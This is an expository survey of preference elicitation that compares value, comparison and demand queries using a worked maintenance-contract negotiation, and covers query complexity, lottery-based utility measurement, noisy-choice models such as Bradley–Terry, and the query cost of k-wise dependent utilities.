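# Value queries and comparison queries in preference elicitation

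## Utilities, elicitors and the questions they ask

Preference elicitation is the problem of learning what an agent wants by asking it well-chosen questions. The agent can be a person, a company or a program acting for either. Auctioneers face the problem when they divide goods among bidders, mediators when they look for a deal that two parties will both accept, and committees when they vote on more options than their members want to rank. *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries* (Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm, 2003) gives the example of Alice, who asks a program to buy her a holiday. The program first has to find out how much a trip to Hawaii is worth to her compared with a trip to the Bahamas, and whether entertainment booked in advance would add much.

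The job would be short if Alice valued every item separately, because she could give a value for each flight, hotel room and show, and the program could add them up. But some items are complements, which are worth more together than apart, like a flight to Hawaii and a hotel room there. Others are substitutes, which are worth less together, like flights to Hawaii and the Bahamas on the same day. When items interact like this, the program can't work out the value of a package from the values of its parts, and may have to ask about whole packages.

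Each of n items is either in or out of a package, so there are 2ⁿ possible packages. Ten items make 1,024 and twenty make more than a million. The same count applies to contracts with n yes-or-no terms, the setting Robu and Klein (2025) study in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes in complex, interdependent issue negotiations*. Fifty terms give about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ contracts, and an agent that valued one every second would need some 36 million years. According to Zinkevich and colleagues, bidders in real auctions bid on only some packages, waste effort on ones they will not win, and miss others they would have won. Even a single value can take work to produce. Conitzer (2014) points out in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* that an agent must determine all its preferences before it can report them all.

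Zinkevich and colleagues reject asking Alice for the rule behind her values because, in practice, people cannot state a formula that completely captures their preferences. They can more naturally say what one particular package is worth to them. Alice's tastes may well have a short description, and if she could state it as a formula, one question would be enough.

### A negotiation with eight possible contracts

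A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An outcome is often a *bundle*, a set of items or accepted terms that the agent values as a whole.

Take a firm, A, that is negotiating a maintenance contract with a supplier, B. Three terms are open: weekend call-outs (x₁), a stock of spare parts on site (x₂) and a resident technician (x₃). Each x is 1 if the parties accept the term and 0 if they leave it out, so that 011 stands for the contract with parts and technician but no weekend call-outs. Both parties measure utility in the same money:

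- A's utility is 6x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + 5x₂x₃.
- B's utility is −4x₁ − 2x₂ − 3x₃.

B has an *additive utility*, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its items' separate values. Here each item is a cost. A's utility has an extra term, 5x₂x₃, because a technician and a stock of parts are worth more together than separately. Robu and Klein write utilities in this polynomial form and call them *k-additive*, where k is the largest number of items that appear together in one term. They are also called *k-wise dependent utilities*, and A's is 2-wise dependent.

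| Contract | Terms accepted | A's utility | B's utility | Total | Pareto-efficient without payments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 100 | call-outs | 6 | −4 | 2 | yes |
| 010 | parts | 3 | −2 | 1 | yes |
| 001 | technician | 2 | −3 | −1 | no |
| 110 | call-outs, parts | 9 | −6 | 3 | no |
| 101 | call-outs, technician | 8 | −7 | 1 | no |
| 011 | parts, technician | 10 | −5 | 5 | yes |
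| 111 | all three | 16 | −9 | 7 | yes |

The total is the contract's *social welfare*, the sum of the agents' utilities for it. It is highest, at 7, when the parties accept everything, and second highest, at 5, for 011. Adding the two columns makes sense only if a unit of A's utility is worth the same as a unit of B's. That assumption is natural when both utilities are sums of money, but much stronger when they are not.

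An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no change would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Contract 110 is not Pareto efficient, because switching to 011 raises A's utility from 9 to 10 and B's from −6 to −5. Contract 011 also rules out 101, and 010 rules out 001. The other five contracts are all Pareto efficient, including the one in which nothing happens, so Pareto efficiency alone doesn't determine which to choose. The contract with the highest total utility is always Pareto efficient, since any change that helped one agent and hurt nobody would raise the total.

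Without a payment, B would never sign 111, which would leave it 9 worse off. Robu and Klein therefore let a payment accompany the deal. If A pays B 12, A comes out 4 ahead and B 3 ahead, and any payment between 9 and 16 leaves both better off than no contract. Payments also shrink the set of efficient deals. If the parties have settled on 011 at some price, adding weekend call-outs would gain A another 6 and lose B another 4, so each gains 1 if A pays 5 more. The same reasoning rules out every contract except 111, because once the parties can pay each other freely, the efficient contract is the one with the highest total utility.

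### Value, comparison and demand queries

The *elicitor* is the person or program that asks an agent questions about its preferences. In the maintenance negotiation, this could be a mediator who starts with a blank table.

In a *value query*, the elicitor asks an agent what number it assigns to one outcome. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) words the question for a bidder in an auction as "How much are you willing to pay for this bundle of items?" A mediator would ask, "What is the contract with call-outs and a technician, but no parts, worth to you?" Agent A answers 8 and agent B answers −7.

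A *comparison query* asks an agent which of two outcomes it prefers, such as "Would you rather have call-outs and a technician, or call-outs and parts?" Here A and B both choose the parts, A because 9 is more than 8 and B because a loss of 6 is better than a loss of 7. The mediator learns which outcome each prefers, but not by how much. The answer is a single bit. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), where voters judge pairs of candidate responses to a given context, the bit is 1 if the voter's utility for the first response is at least as high as for the second, and 0 otherwise. The paper follows the usual practice in value alignment research of not having voters state their utilities, on the ground that this is typically too much to ask.

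The third common type is the *demand query*, in which the elicitor states a price for each item and asks, in the words of Blum and colleagues, "what subset of items would you choose to buy?" The truthful answer is the bundle with the greatest value minus total price. If call-outs cost 7, parts 4 and a technician 5, A would buy the parts and the technician together, worth 10 to it, for 9, but would buy neither alone. The agent has in effect searched all eight bundles before replying, so demand queries are more powerful than value queries. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) notes that a moderate number of demand queries can replace a value query, while the reverse fails for many natural classes of preferences. Demand queries are also the kind auctioneers use in practice, according to *Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2024).

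Blumrosen and Nisan (2005), in *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I*, list other types of query, including the marginal-value query, which asks how much a bidder would pay for one more item given what it already holds. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, used language models to ask simulated bidders open-ended questions alongside value and demand queries.

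### Choosing the next question, and counting them

An elicitor usually does better by asking adaptively, with each question depending on the answers so far, than by writing out a fixed questionnaire in advance. For example, if an agent has said that it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, the elicitor doesn't need to ask it to compare X and Z. In Blumrosen and Nisan's definition of an iterative auction, the auctioneer sends one query to one bidder at each stage, and may choose both the query and the bidder based on all earlier replies.

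To choose its questions well, the elicitor needs a record of what it has learned. It can keep the set of all utility functions that fit the answers and look for the question that will shrink the set fastest. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) does this with comparison queries, assuming that the agent never makes a mistake. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) describes both this approach and an alternative, which is to start with a probability distribution over possible utility functions and revise it as answers come in.

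*Query complexity* is the number of queries needed, usually in the worst case, to reach a stated goal. The worst case is the agent that requires the most queries among those the elicitor's assumptions allow. For example, an agent might want exactly one of the 2ⁿ contracts and value the rest at zero. If the elicitor asks for values one contract at a time, each answer of zero eliminates only one candidate, so it can take 2ⁿ − 1 questions to find out which contract the agent wants. The argument comes from *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), where the hidden object is a string of n zeros and ones. The worst case is a manageable seven questions for three terms, but about 10¹⁵ for fifty, which is far too many to ask.

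The most important property of an elicitor is therefore how fast its number of queries grows with the number of items, n. An elicitor that needs n² queries will ask 2,500 for fifty items. Blumrosen and Nisan call a protocol efficient if the resources it uses grow polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the number of bidders, the number of items and the number of bits needed to write down a value.

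This theoretical standard can be a poor guide to what people will put up with, because it counts every question as one, however hard it is to answer. Huang and colleagues observe that auctions with polynomial query complexity often remain impractical because a single query may be a heavy burden on a human bidder. Soumalias and colleagues report that large spectrum auctions, in which telephone companies and others buy radio frequencies, can run to over 100 rounds, each requiring complex business modelling by the bidders.

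### Three goals

Query complexity is always relative to a goal, and elicitors have had at least three different ones in mind.

The most ambitious goal is to learn an agent's whole utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. This might be useful to Alice's program if it did not yet have the list of available flights or their prices, because with the full function it could respond to any set of prices without asking her again.

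A more modest aim is to learn the agent's ranking of the outcomes without learning their numerical utilities. This suits voting, where ballots are usually rankings.

Or the elicitor may want only enough information to choose an outcome. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) argues for this aim with a single decision maker, because complete information about preferences is burdensome to collect and usually unnecessary for an optimal decision. The paper treats questioning and deciding as one process, in which the elicitor weighs the burden of another question against how much the answer might improve the decision. With several agents, the elicitor may be able to skip more questions, since one agent's answers can make questions to another unnecessary. In the maintenance negotiation, a mediator who has narrowed the choice to 111 and 011 needs to know only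 that weekend call-outs are worth more to A than avoiding them is worth to B, not whether the figures are 6 and 4 or 60 and 40.

Conitzer divides the goals of an election slightly differently, into finding the winner, finding the group's aggregate ranking, and finding every voter's complete ranking. An elicitor that needs only the winner can skip a voter's opinions about candidates who can no longer win, given the other votes. Conitzer nonetheless concentrates on complete rankings, and argues that elicitation helps even there, because simple questions give voters a systematic way to work out what they think, and an elicitor that has questioned some voters can better predict the next voter's preferences.

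### Where the field came from

The oldest of the three sources of preference elicitation is decision analysis, which uses probability and utility theory to help people make hard choices. *Decision Analysis in Management Science* (Smith and von Winterfeldt, 2004) traces its foundations to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Utilities became something one could elicit in 1947, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed, in the second edition of their book on game theory, how to construct a numerical utility function from an agent's preferences among gambles. Ronald Howard coined the term "decision analysis" in 1966, and Howard Raiffa published an introductory text two years later. Analysts would ask a client, for instance, what guaranteed sum would be just as good as a given gamble. In a 1976 book, Ralph Keeney and Raiffa extended the methods to outcomes with several attributes. Raiffa's personal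 account, *Decision Analysis*, calls that book the "first serious attempt" at analytical techniques for the value side of decisions.

Combinatorial auctions let bidders bid on bundles, so preference elicitation had to deal with many agents and exponentially many outcomes. *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice* (Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg, 2022) describes an early example, a 1922 auction of 70 residence sites in Alameda, California, that allowed bids on single parcels and an "entirety bid" on all of them. The winning bids on the separate parcels came to $164,243.50, but after an appeal, an entirety bid of $350,000 won. The formal theory dates from *A Combinatorial Auction Mechanism for Airport Time Slot Allocation* (Rassenti, Smith and Bulfin, 1982). Airlines needed to bid on bundles because a take-off slot is of little use without a landing slot at the other end. Later applications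 included bus routes, haulage contracts and radio spectrum. Blum and colleagues credit Wolfram Conen and Tuomas Sandholm with proposing in 2001 that the auctioneer question bidders step by step instead of waiting for complete bids.

The practice of counting queries comes from computational learning theory. Angluin studied a learner that tries to identify an unknown set by questioning a teacher. In a *membership query*, the learner names an element and the teacher replies whether it belongs to the set. In Blum and colleagues' translation to preference elicitation, an item is a yes-or-no feature, a bundle is an example, the bidder's utility function is the function to learn, and a value query is a membership query whose answer can be any number. Angluin's learner can also make an *equivalence query*, in which it proposes a complete hypothesis and receives a counterexample if the hypothesis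 is wrong. This query does not carry over, because few bidders could check a complete description of their own preferences and find the mistake in it. The demand query had no counterpart in learning theory, and learning theorists do not seem to have studied it before it came to them from auctions.

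## What each kind of answer reveals

Every truthful answer to a query rules out some utility functions. If two utility functions imply the same answers to every possible query of one type, no set of queries of that type can tell them apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses this test to compare sources of data about preferences. The paper is about reward learning, in which a program works out from people's behaviour or judgements what score it should try to maximise, but the test also applies to a mediator with a list of questions.

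### Values need a scale

In the maintenance negotiation, A says that the contract with call-outs and a technician (101) is worth 8 to it. The mediator now knows A's utility for 101, but not for any other contract unless it already knows something about how A's values are related. Eight such answers, one per contract, give the mediator A's whole utility function.

An answer of 8 to a value query means little until the elicitor and the agent have agreed on a scale. Money is the obvious unit in a commercial deal. Where money is unsuitable, the elicitor can pick two outcomes as anchors, usually the agent's worst and best, and set them at 0 and 1. Two anchors are enough because they fix the scale's zero and the size of its unit, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for the Celsius scale.

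On the anchored scale, each party's worst contract is at 0 and its best is at 1. A's worst is 000 (no contract) and its best is 111 (the full contract), so its utility for 101 is 8/16, or 0.5. B's worst and best are the reverse, and its utility for 101 is 2/9, or about 0.22. A mediator who hears "0.5" from A learns that A values 101 halfway between its worst and best contracts, but not whether those two differ by $16 or $16 million.

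### Comparisons fix the order and nothing else

A comparison query needs no scale, and its answer is one bit. The eight contracts make 28 pairs. If A compared every pair, the mediator would learn only that A ranks the contracts 111, 011, 110, 101, 100, 010, 001, 000. A could multiply its utilities by ten, cube them, or replace them with the whole numbers from 7 down to 0 without changing any of the 28 answers. In general, two utility functions on a finite set of outcomes give the same comparison answers exactly when some strictly increasing function turns one into the other. Comparisons therefore yield *ordinal information*, the order of the outcomes, while *cardinal information* also includes the sizes of the gaps between them.

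In *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons*, Balcan, Vitercik and White (2016) accept this limit and aim to learn a buyer's valuation only "up to comparisons". Their program predicts which of two bundles the buyer would prefer without estimating what either is worth. Even this is harder without magnitudes, because for many kinds of valuation the method is reliable only on pairs of bundles whose values differ by a large enough factor, and comparisons can't show which pairs those are. The program therefore has to check every pair in a sample of reference bundles and keep the ones that behave as if their values were far enough apart.

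The loss is more serious for a mediator. Suppose the full contract, 111, were worth 12 to A instead of 16. It would still be A's favourite, so A would give the same 28 answers. But B loses 9 from the full contract, so its total would drop from 7 to 3, and 011, with a total of 5, would become the best deal. The mediator should recommend different contracts in the two cases, but it can't distinguish them using comparisons among the eight contracts.

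Knowing the form of A's utility doesn't help much either. Suppose the mediator knows every coefficient in A's formula except the 6 in front of call-outs. Any number between 3 and 7 produces the same ranking of the eight contracts, but the full contract has the highest total if the number is above 4, and 011 does if it is below 4.

If A were choosing alone among outcomes that were certain, it would need only the ranking. When outcomes are uncertain, even a single agent needs to know how much better one is than another. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example with a safe action, worth 0, and a risky one that is equally likely to yield a prize or a loss of 10. Someone who compares the three results without error ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the loss third, however large the prize is. But the risky action is better on average only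 if the prize is worth more than 10.

Magnitudes also matter when some mistakes are unavoidable. *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* (Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that recognises objects by the road. People can say that mistaking a stop sign for a postbox is worse than mistaking it for a red signal. But each such comparison concerns one object, so no number of them shows whether it matters more to get the stop sign right or the postbox right. A designer needs to know this if the program can't get both right.

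### Answering one kind of question with the other

Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019) observe in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* that at most two value queries answer any comparison query. The values can be reused, so one value for each of the eight contracts is enough to answer all 28 comparisons between them.

Recovering values from comparisons is harder, even with a stronger kind of comparison. Amanatidis and colleagues let the elicitor ask whether one outcome is worth at least d times as much as another, for any number d. With enough of these questions, a mediator could learn that A values 111 at 1.6 times 011. But it couldn't find or even approximate the actual values, 16 and 10, because A would give the same answers if all its utilities were twice as large.

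Comparisons can reveal an agent's numerical values if the elicitor can assume that each agent's values are never negative and add up to 1. For example, an agent that values two options at half as much as its favourite each, and the rest at nothing, must value the favourite at 0.5. Amanatidis and colleagues use this assumption to approximate an agent's value for its favourite among m options with a number of comparisons that grows as (log m)².

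A comparison can bound an option's value if the elicitor already knows the utility of the other option. Money is the simplest option to compare against. The mediator can ask A, "Would you rather have contract 101, or no contract and a payment of 5?" A prefers the contract, so the contract is worth at least 5. When the mediator raises the payment to 10, A prefers the money, so the contract is worth at most 10. Each answer is still a single bit, but it now bounds the contract's value in money.

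The efficient way to choose the payments is *bisection*, which means always asking about the middle of the remaining range. If an outcome is worth between $0 and $1,000, the elicitor asks about $500 first, then $250 or $750 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the range to about $0.98.

### The standard gamble

Lotteries can be used to measure utility when money can't. The *standard gamble* gives the agent its best outcome with probability p and its worst with probability 1 − p. If those outcomes have utilities 1 and 0, the gamble's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the elicitor can set it to any value from 0 to 1 by varying p. If an agent is indifferent between some outcome and the gamble with p = 0.3, its utility for that outcome is 0.3.

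An elicitor who asks the agent to name the probability p that would make it indifferent between an outcome and a gamble is asking a value query. Darius Braziunas and Craig Boutilier, in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, prefer to set p themselves and ask only whether the agent would take the outcome or the gamble. Bisection works here too, and the table follows it for B and contract 101, assuming B judges gambles by their average payoff. The gamble gives B no contract (its best outcome) with the stated probability, and otherwise the full contract (its worst).

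| Question | Probability of no contract | B chooses | Range left for B's utility for 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | the gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | the gamble | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 101 | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | 101 | 0.1875 to 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.2188 | 101 | 0.2188 to 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.2344 | the gamble | 0.2188 to 0.2344 |
| 7 | 0.2266 | the gamble | 0.2188 to 0.2266 |

Seven comparisons leave a range less than 0.01 wide around the true figure of 2/9.

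The method rests on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which applies to an agent whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions:

- *Completeness:* the agent can rank any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity:* if it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N.
- *Continuity:* if it prefers x to y and y to z, some lottery between x and z is exactly as good as y. This gives the bisection a point to close in on.
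- *Independence:* if it prefers L to M, it still does after someone mixes both, in the same proportion, with a third lottery.

Such an agent chooses as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. Its choices determine that function up to a *positive affine transformation*, which means that au + b describes them as well as u does, for any b and any positive a. Skalse and colleagues point out that any other change to the function alters some of the agent's preferences among lotteries. The numbers a and b set the unit and the zero point, and the two anchors fix both.

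This reveals far more than comparisons between guaranteed outcomes do, because it fixes the ratios between differences in utility. A gains 7 by moving from 110 to 111 and 1 by moving from 101 to 110, so the first gain is seven times the second on every permitted scale. The mediator who couldn't tell whether the full contract was worth 16 or 12 to A can now find out with one question, again if A judges gambles by their average payoff. The mediator offers A a choice between 011 for certain and a 70% chance of 111, with no contract otherwise. The gamble is worth 11.2 if the full contract is worth 16 and 8.4 if it is worth 12, while 011 is worth 10 either way.

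It is less clear what a utility from the standard gamble measures. Someone might be indifferent between $400 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. The standard gamble then gives the $400 a utility of 0.5, although it is only 0.4 of the way from nothing to $1,000. The two numbers differ because the gamble also reflects the person's attitude to risk, and they would differ even if people answered different kinds of question consistently. *Expected utility* (2002) quotes two theorists who thought such numbers described only choices under risk. Leonard Savage warned in 1954 against confusing von Neumann–Morgenstern utility with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", and Kenneth Arrow had called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept" in 1951. An elicitor can safely use a utility found with lotteries to predict choices among lotteries,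 but needs a further assumption to treat it as a measure of how much the agent cares about outcomes that are certain.

### What one value is worth in comparisons

A value query replaces about as many comparison queries as its answer has bits, which is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the range divided by the precision. With q yes-or-no answers, an elicitor can distinguish at most 2^q possibilities. For example, there are 1,001 whole-dollar values from $0 to $1,000. Nine comparisons can distinguish only 512 of them, so no method can guarantee finding the right value in nine, but bisection can in ten.

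Extra precision adds few comparisons because the number needed grows logarithmically. Finding a value to the nearest cent instead of the nearest dollar takes seventeen comparisons instead of ten. If the elicitor has no upper limit to start from, it can find one by doubling the payment until the agent takes the money. For an outcome worth $700, it would ask eleven questions, about $1, $2, $4 and so on up to $1,024, and then nine more to search between $512 and $1,024.

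The exchange rate between comparisons and values holds only if the elicitor has something of known value to compare against. Without it, no number of comparisons can determine a value. Using value queries to make a comparison can be wasteful, since an elicitor that asks for two dollar values only to find out which is larger collects about twenty bits to learn one.

### Yardsticks made from the options themselves

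An elicitor who can't use money or lotteries can sometimes learn how much different cases matter by asking people to compare groups of them. Bhatia and colleagues' program asks which of two sets of decisions, covering k cases, has the higher total utility. If someone would give up nine correctly recognised postboxes for one correctly recognised stop sign, but not ten, the stop sign matters between nine and ten times as much as a postbox. In their analysis, the part of the program's loss that comes from not knowing how much each case matters shrinks in proportion to 1/k. When the answers contain no errors, the number of questions for n cases grows only as n log k. However, the person answering has to judge k cases at once. At the extreme, they compare two complete decision rules over every case they could meet, and Bhatia and colleagues note that von Neumann and Morgenstern's comparisons between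 lotteries are a special case of this.

When options have measurable attributes, comparisons can also reveal how much weight an agent gives each attribute. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies an agent whose utility is a weighted sum of m attributes, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The elicitor can offer a choice between more of one attribute and more of another, then adjust the amounts until the agent's choice flips, which shows the ratio of the two weights. Bisecting this way finds all the weights to within ε, using a number of comparisons that grows as m log(√m/ε).

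Comparisons reveal an agent's weights only if the elicitor chooses the pairs. Ge and colleagues describe a case where one option in every question is better on every attribute. Every agent prefers that option whatever its weights are, so even unlimited, perfectly accurate answers reveal nothing about the weights. A yes-or-no term such as a resident technician raises a similar difficulty, because the mediator can't offer A slightly more of it.

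### Magnitudes from mistakes

People don't always choose the option they like better, and they plausibly slip more often when two options are close. If so, their error rate carries information about the gap. The most widely used model of this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an agent chooses a over b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b))).

When two options have equal utility, the agent chooses each half the time. A utility gap of 1 makes the agent choose the better option 73% of the time, a gap of 2 makes it 88%, and a gap of 3 makes it 95%. An elicitor can invert the formula to calculate the gap from the agent's choices. If the agent chooses a with frequency p, the gap is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), called the *log-odds*.

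According to a result in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), the full set of these probabilities determines the agent's utilities up to an additive constant. In this respect, noisy comparisons reveal more than lotteries, which leave the unit of utility arbitrary. With noisy comparisons, the amount of noise sets the unit, and a gap of 1 is defined as the gap at which the agent chooses the higher-utility option 73% of the time. But the elicitor has to know how noisy the agent is, because an agent with twice the noise and gaps twice as large gives the same answers.

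Skalse and colleagues prove that, under this model and given unlimited data, an agent who makes mistakes tells the elicitor more than one who never does, because perfect answers reveal only how the agent ranks the options. Ge and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their pairs in which one option is better on every attribute. Perfect answers to those questions reveal nothing about the weights, but if the mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model, their frequency reveals something.

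With limited data, the estimated gap can be imprecise. If an agent answers the same question 100 times and the true gap is 1, the standard error of the estimate is still about 0.23. In the table above, seven comparisons with a lottery gave a more precise estimate, though B made no mistakes there.

The more serious weakness is that the magnitudes depend as much on the model as on the agent. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise don't reveal magnitudes. If an agent misreads one question in ten, it chooses the better option 90% of the time whether the gap is tiny or enormous. Even two standard models can give different magnitudes for the same choices. The Thurstone–Mosteller model has the same form as Bradley–Terry but draws the noise from a normal distribution. Suppose an agent chooses a over b 73% of the time and c over d 99% of the time. The second gap is 4.6 times the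 first under Bradley–Terry and 3.8 times under Thurstone–Mosteller.

Elicitors also often pool answers from many people, since few people will answer the same question a hundred times. But if 73% of them firmly prefer a and 27% firmly prefer b, the percentages measure how many people prefer each option, not how much the choice matters to any of them.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) adds another source of confusion, how closely people look. In its model, the log-odds of a choice are η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in utility that the person would see on full reflection, β is how closely the person attends to that difference, and η is any default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the first option. An even split can mean that two options are equally good or that a large difference is hard to spot, as when one of two fluent responses contains a subtle error. With β at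 zero and no default tendency, the answers are coin flips, and collecting more of them gives no information about Δ. When attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers the elicitor needs to tell which option is better.

If attention varies from pair to pair, the Bradley–Terry model can even get the order wrong. Xing's example has three options, X, Y and Z, with true utilities 2, 1 and 0. In one case, people choose X over Y 60% of the time, X over Z 60% of the time, and Y over Z 88% of the time, so the majority choice is correct for every pair. But under Bradley–Terry the gaps between utilities must add up, so rates of 60% for X over Y and 88% for Y over Z imply about 92% for X over Z. No set of utilities fits all three observed rates, and the best-fitting utilities put Y above X. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because any utilities and any levels of attention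 can reproduce the observed percentages exactly, given suitable default tendencies.

Xing looked for this pattern in real answers, using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. No set of utilities can reproduce 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, measured as a weighted sum of squares, whereas sampling error alone would produce about 2.5% (p = 0.008). So the Bradley–Terry model fits these votes closely but not exactly. The result doesn't show that inattention is the cause, because pooling votes from many people asking about many things can create the same pattern, as Xing acknowledges.

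### Adding up two agents' numbers

A mediator who has found both parties' utilities still needs a reason to add them. If the mediator used the standard gamble and put each party on its own scale from 0 to 1, the full contract would score 1 for A and 0 for B, a total of 1. Contract 011 would score 0.625 for A and 0.444 for B, a total of 1.07, the highest of the eight. In money, the full contract came first. Both sets of numbers describe A and B correctly, but their totals rank the contracts differently because they use different exchange rates between A's units and B's. On the 0-to-1 scales, B's range of 9 counts as much as A's range of 16, so each dollar of B's has 1.78 times the weight of a dollar of A's.

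Value and comparison queries can't determine the exchange rate between agents' utilities, because each query covers only one agent's own outcomes. If we multiplied all of B's utilities by ten, B would still rank every contract and every lottery the same way and give the same answers on a 0-to-1 scale.

A similar problem arises within a single agent, where it is easier to solve. Braziunas and Boutilier divide a customer's utility into terms that each depend on a few attributes, and measure each term on its own scale from 0 to 1. To add the terms up, their program must also ask about complete outcomes to learn how much each term's range matters. They tested this on simulated customers choosing a rental car with 26 attributes. In fewer than 40 questions, most of the strategies that asked only about small groups of attributes reduced the maximum utility a customer could lose by following the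 program's recommendation from 0.30 to 0.05. Only the strategies that also asked about complete outcomes reduced it to zero. A customer can answer such questions because all the terms are parts of one set of preferences. A and B have no common set of preferences that the mediator could ask about in the same way.

If A can pay B, the mediator doesn't have to decide whose dollar matters more. Without payments, a mediator who adds up dollar values is assuming that a dollar is worth the same to everybody, which is hard to defend if one party is much poorer. Rescaling each party's utilities to run from 0 to 1, or to add up to 1, also requires an assumption about how much each party's gains count.

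Economists have long disagreed over whether any such assumption could be correct. According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, most came to accept Lionel Robbins's 1930s view that every mind is inscrutable to others and that comparisons of utility between people are impossible, or at least unscientific. The essay itself makes a commonsense case for such comparisons. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, takes a middle position and works out what follows if people can make these comparisons only roughly. Pivato finds that even very weak assumptions can narrow the choice to a relatively small set of outcomes.

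A rough comparison can be enough, as in the maintenance contract. Suppose that payments are impossible and that a dollar to B counts w times as much as a dollar to A. The full contract is best when w is below 1.5, 011 is best from 1.5 to 2, and having no contract is best above 2. A mediator who is sure only that w is between 0.5 and 1.4 can therefore recommend the full contract. Contracts 100 and 010 are also Pareto efficient, but neither is best at any value of w.

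## How many value queries different preference structures need

An elicitor that knows nothing about the form of an agent's utility function has to ask about every bundle, because it can't work out any bundle's value from the values of the others. With n items, that takes 2ⁿ − 1 value queries, assuming the empty bundle is worth 0.

Learning an additive utility takes only n queries, one for each item on its own. B's utility in the maintenance negotiation is additive, so three queries are enough. B answers −4, −2 and −3, and the mediator can add these to get B's utility for the full contract, −9.

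This works only if the mediator is right that B's utility is additive. B would have given the same three answers if it charged extra for supplying parts and a technician together, and the mediator would not find out unless it asked about a combination. Any method that uses fewer than 2ⁿ − 1 queries depends on an assumption of this kind. The usual query counts also assume that the agent answers without error.

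### Interactions within small groups

In a k-wise dependent utility, each group of up to k items can add its own amount to a bundle's value. The elicitor finds these amounts by subtraction. It asks for the value of each single item, then of each pair, and subtracts the two single values from the pair's value to get the amount the pair adds. For a group of three, it subtracts the amounts for the three items and the three pairs inside the group from the group's value.

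The method takes one query per possible group. With fifty items and k = 2, that means 1,275 queries, 50 for single items and 1,225 for pairs. No choice of fewer queries can guarantee success, because each answer gives one linear equation in 1,275 unknown amounts, and a system with fewer equations than unknowns doesn't have a unique solution.

If the elicitor knows which groups of items interact, it needs only one query for each term the utility function contains. Suppose the mediator knows that parts and a technician are the only items that interact for A. It asks about 100, 010, 001 and 011, and A answers 6, 3, 2 and 10. The interaction is worth 10 − 3 − 2 = 5, so these four queries give the mediator A's whole utility function. If it knew only that A's utility was 2-wise dependent, it would also have to ask about 110 and 101, and would find that those pairs don't interact.

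The count grows roughly as nᵏ/k!. With fifty items, it is 20,875 for k = 3 and 251,175 for k = 4. That is a lot of questions for a person, but the count is polynomial in n for any fixed k. Conitzer, Sandholm and Santi (2005) show in *Combinatorial Auctions with K-Wise Dependent Valuations* that value queries alone take a super-polynomial number of questions if the size of the interacting groups increases with the number of items, however slowly.

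For example, suppose that groups of up to log₂ n items can interact. With 16 items, there are 2,516 groups of up to four. With 64 items, there are about 83 million groups of up to six, and with 256 items, there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ groups of up to eight. The first quadrupling of n multiplies the count by about 33,000 and the second by about five million, whereas a polynomial such as n³ grows by a factor of 64 each time.

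Subtraction also lets errors build up. To predict the value of all fifty items from the values of single items and pairs, the elicitor adds the 1,225 pair values and subtracts each single-item value 48 times. If each answer could be wrong by $1, the prediction could be wrong by $3,625. *Tight L∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (2026) studies how many noisy answers an elicitor needs to learn such functions. Its lower bounds apply even to elicitors that choose each question based on earlier answers.

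### A few valuable groups of any size

If most of the 1,275 possible terms are zero, an elicitor that asks about every pair uses most of its questions to find zeros. Zinkevich and colleagues study a case, which they call *toolbox* preferences, where the elicitor can find the nonzero terms directly. An agent has m tasks, each with a value and a set of required tools, and a bundle of tools is worth the total value of the tasks the agent can do with it. For example, the tools might be patents and the tasks might be making medicines that each require several patents. The elicitor doesn't know the tasks, and a task can require any number of tools.

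The elicitor first asks for the value of the full set of items. If that value is not zero, the elicitor removes items one at a time, putting an item back whenever its removal brings the value down to zero. The remaining items are exactly the tools for one task. The elicitor then subtracts that task's value from the value of every bundle that contains those tools, and repeats the process with the remaining values.

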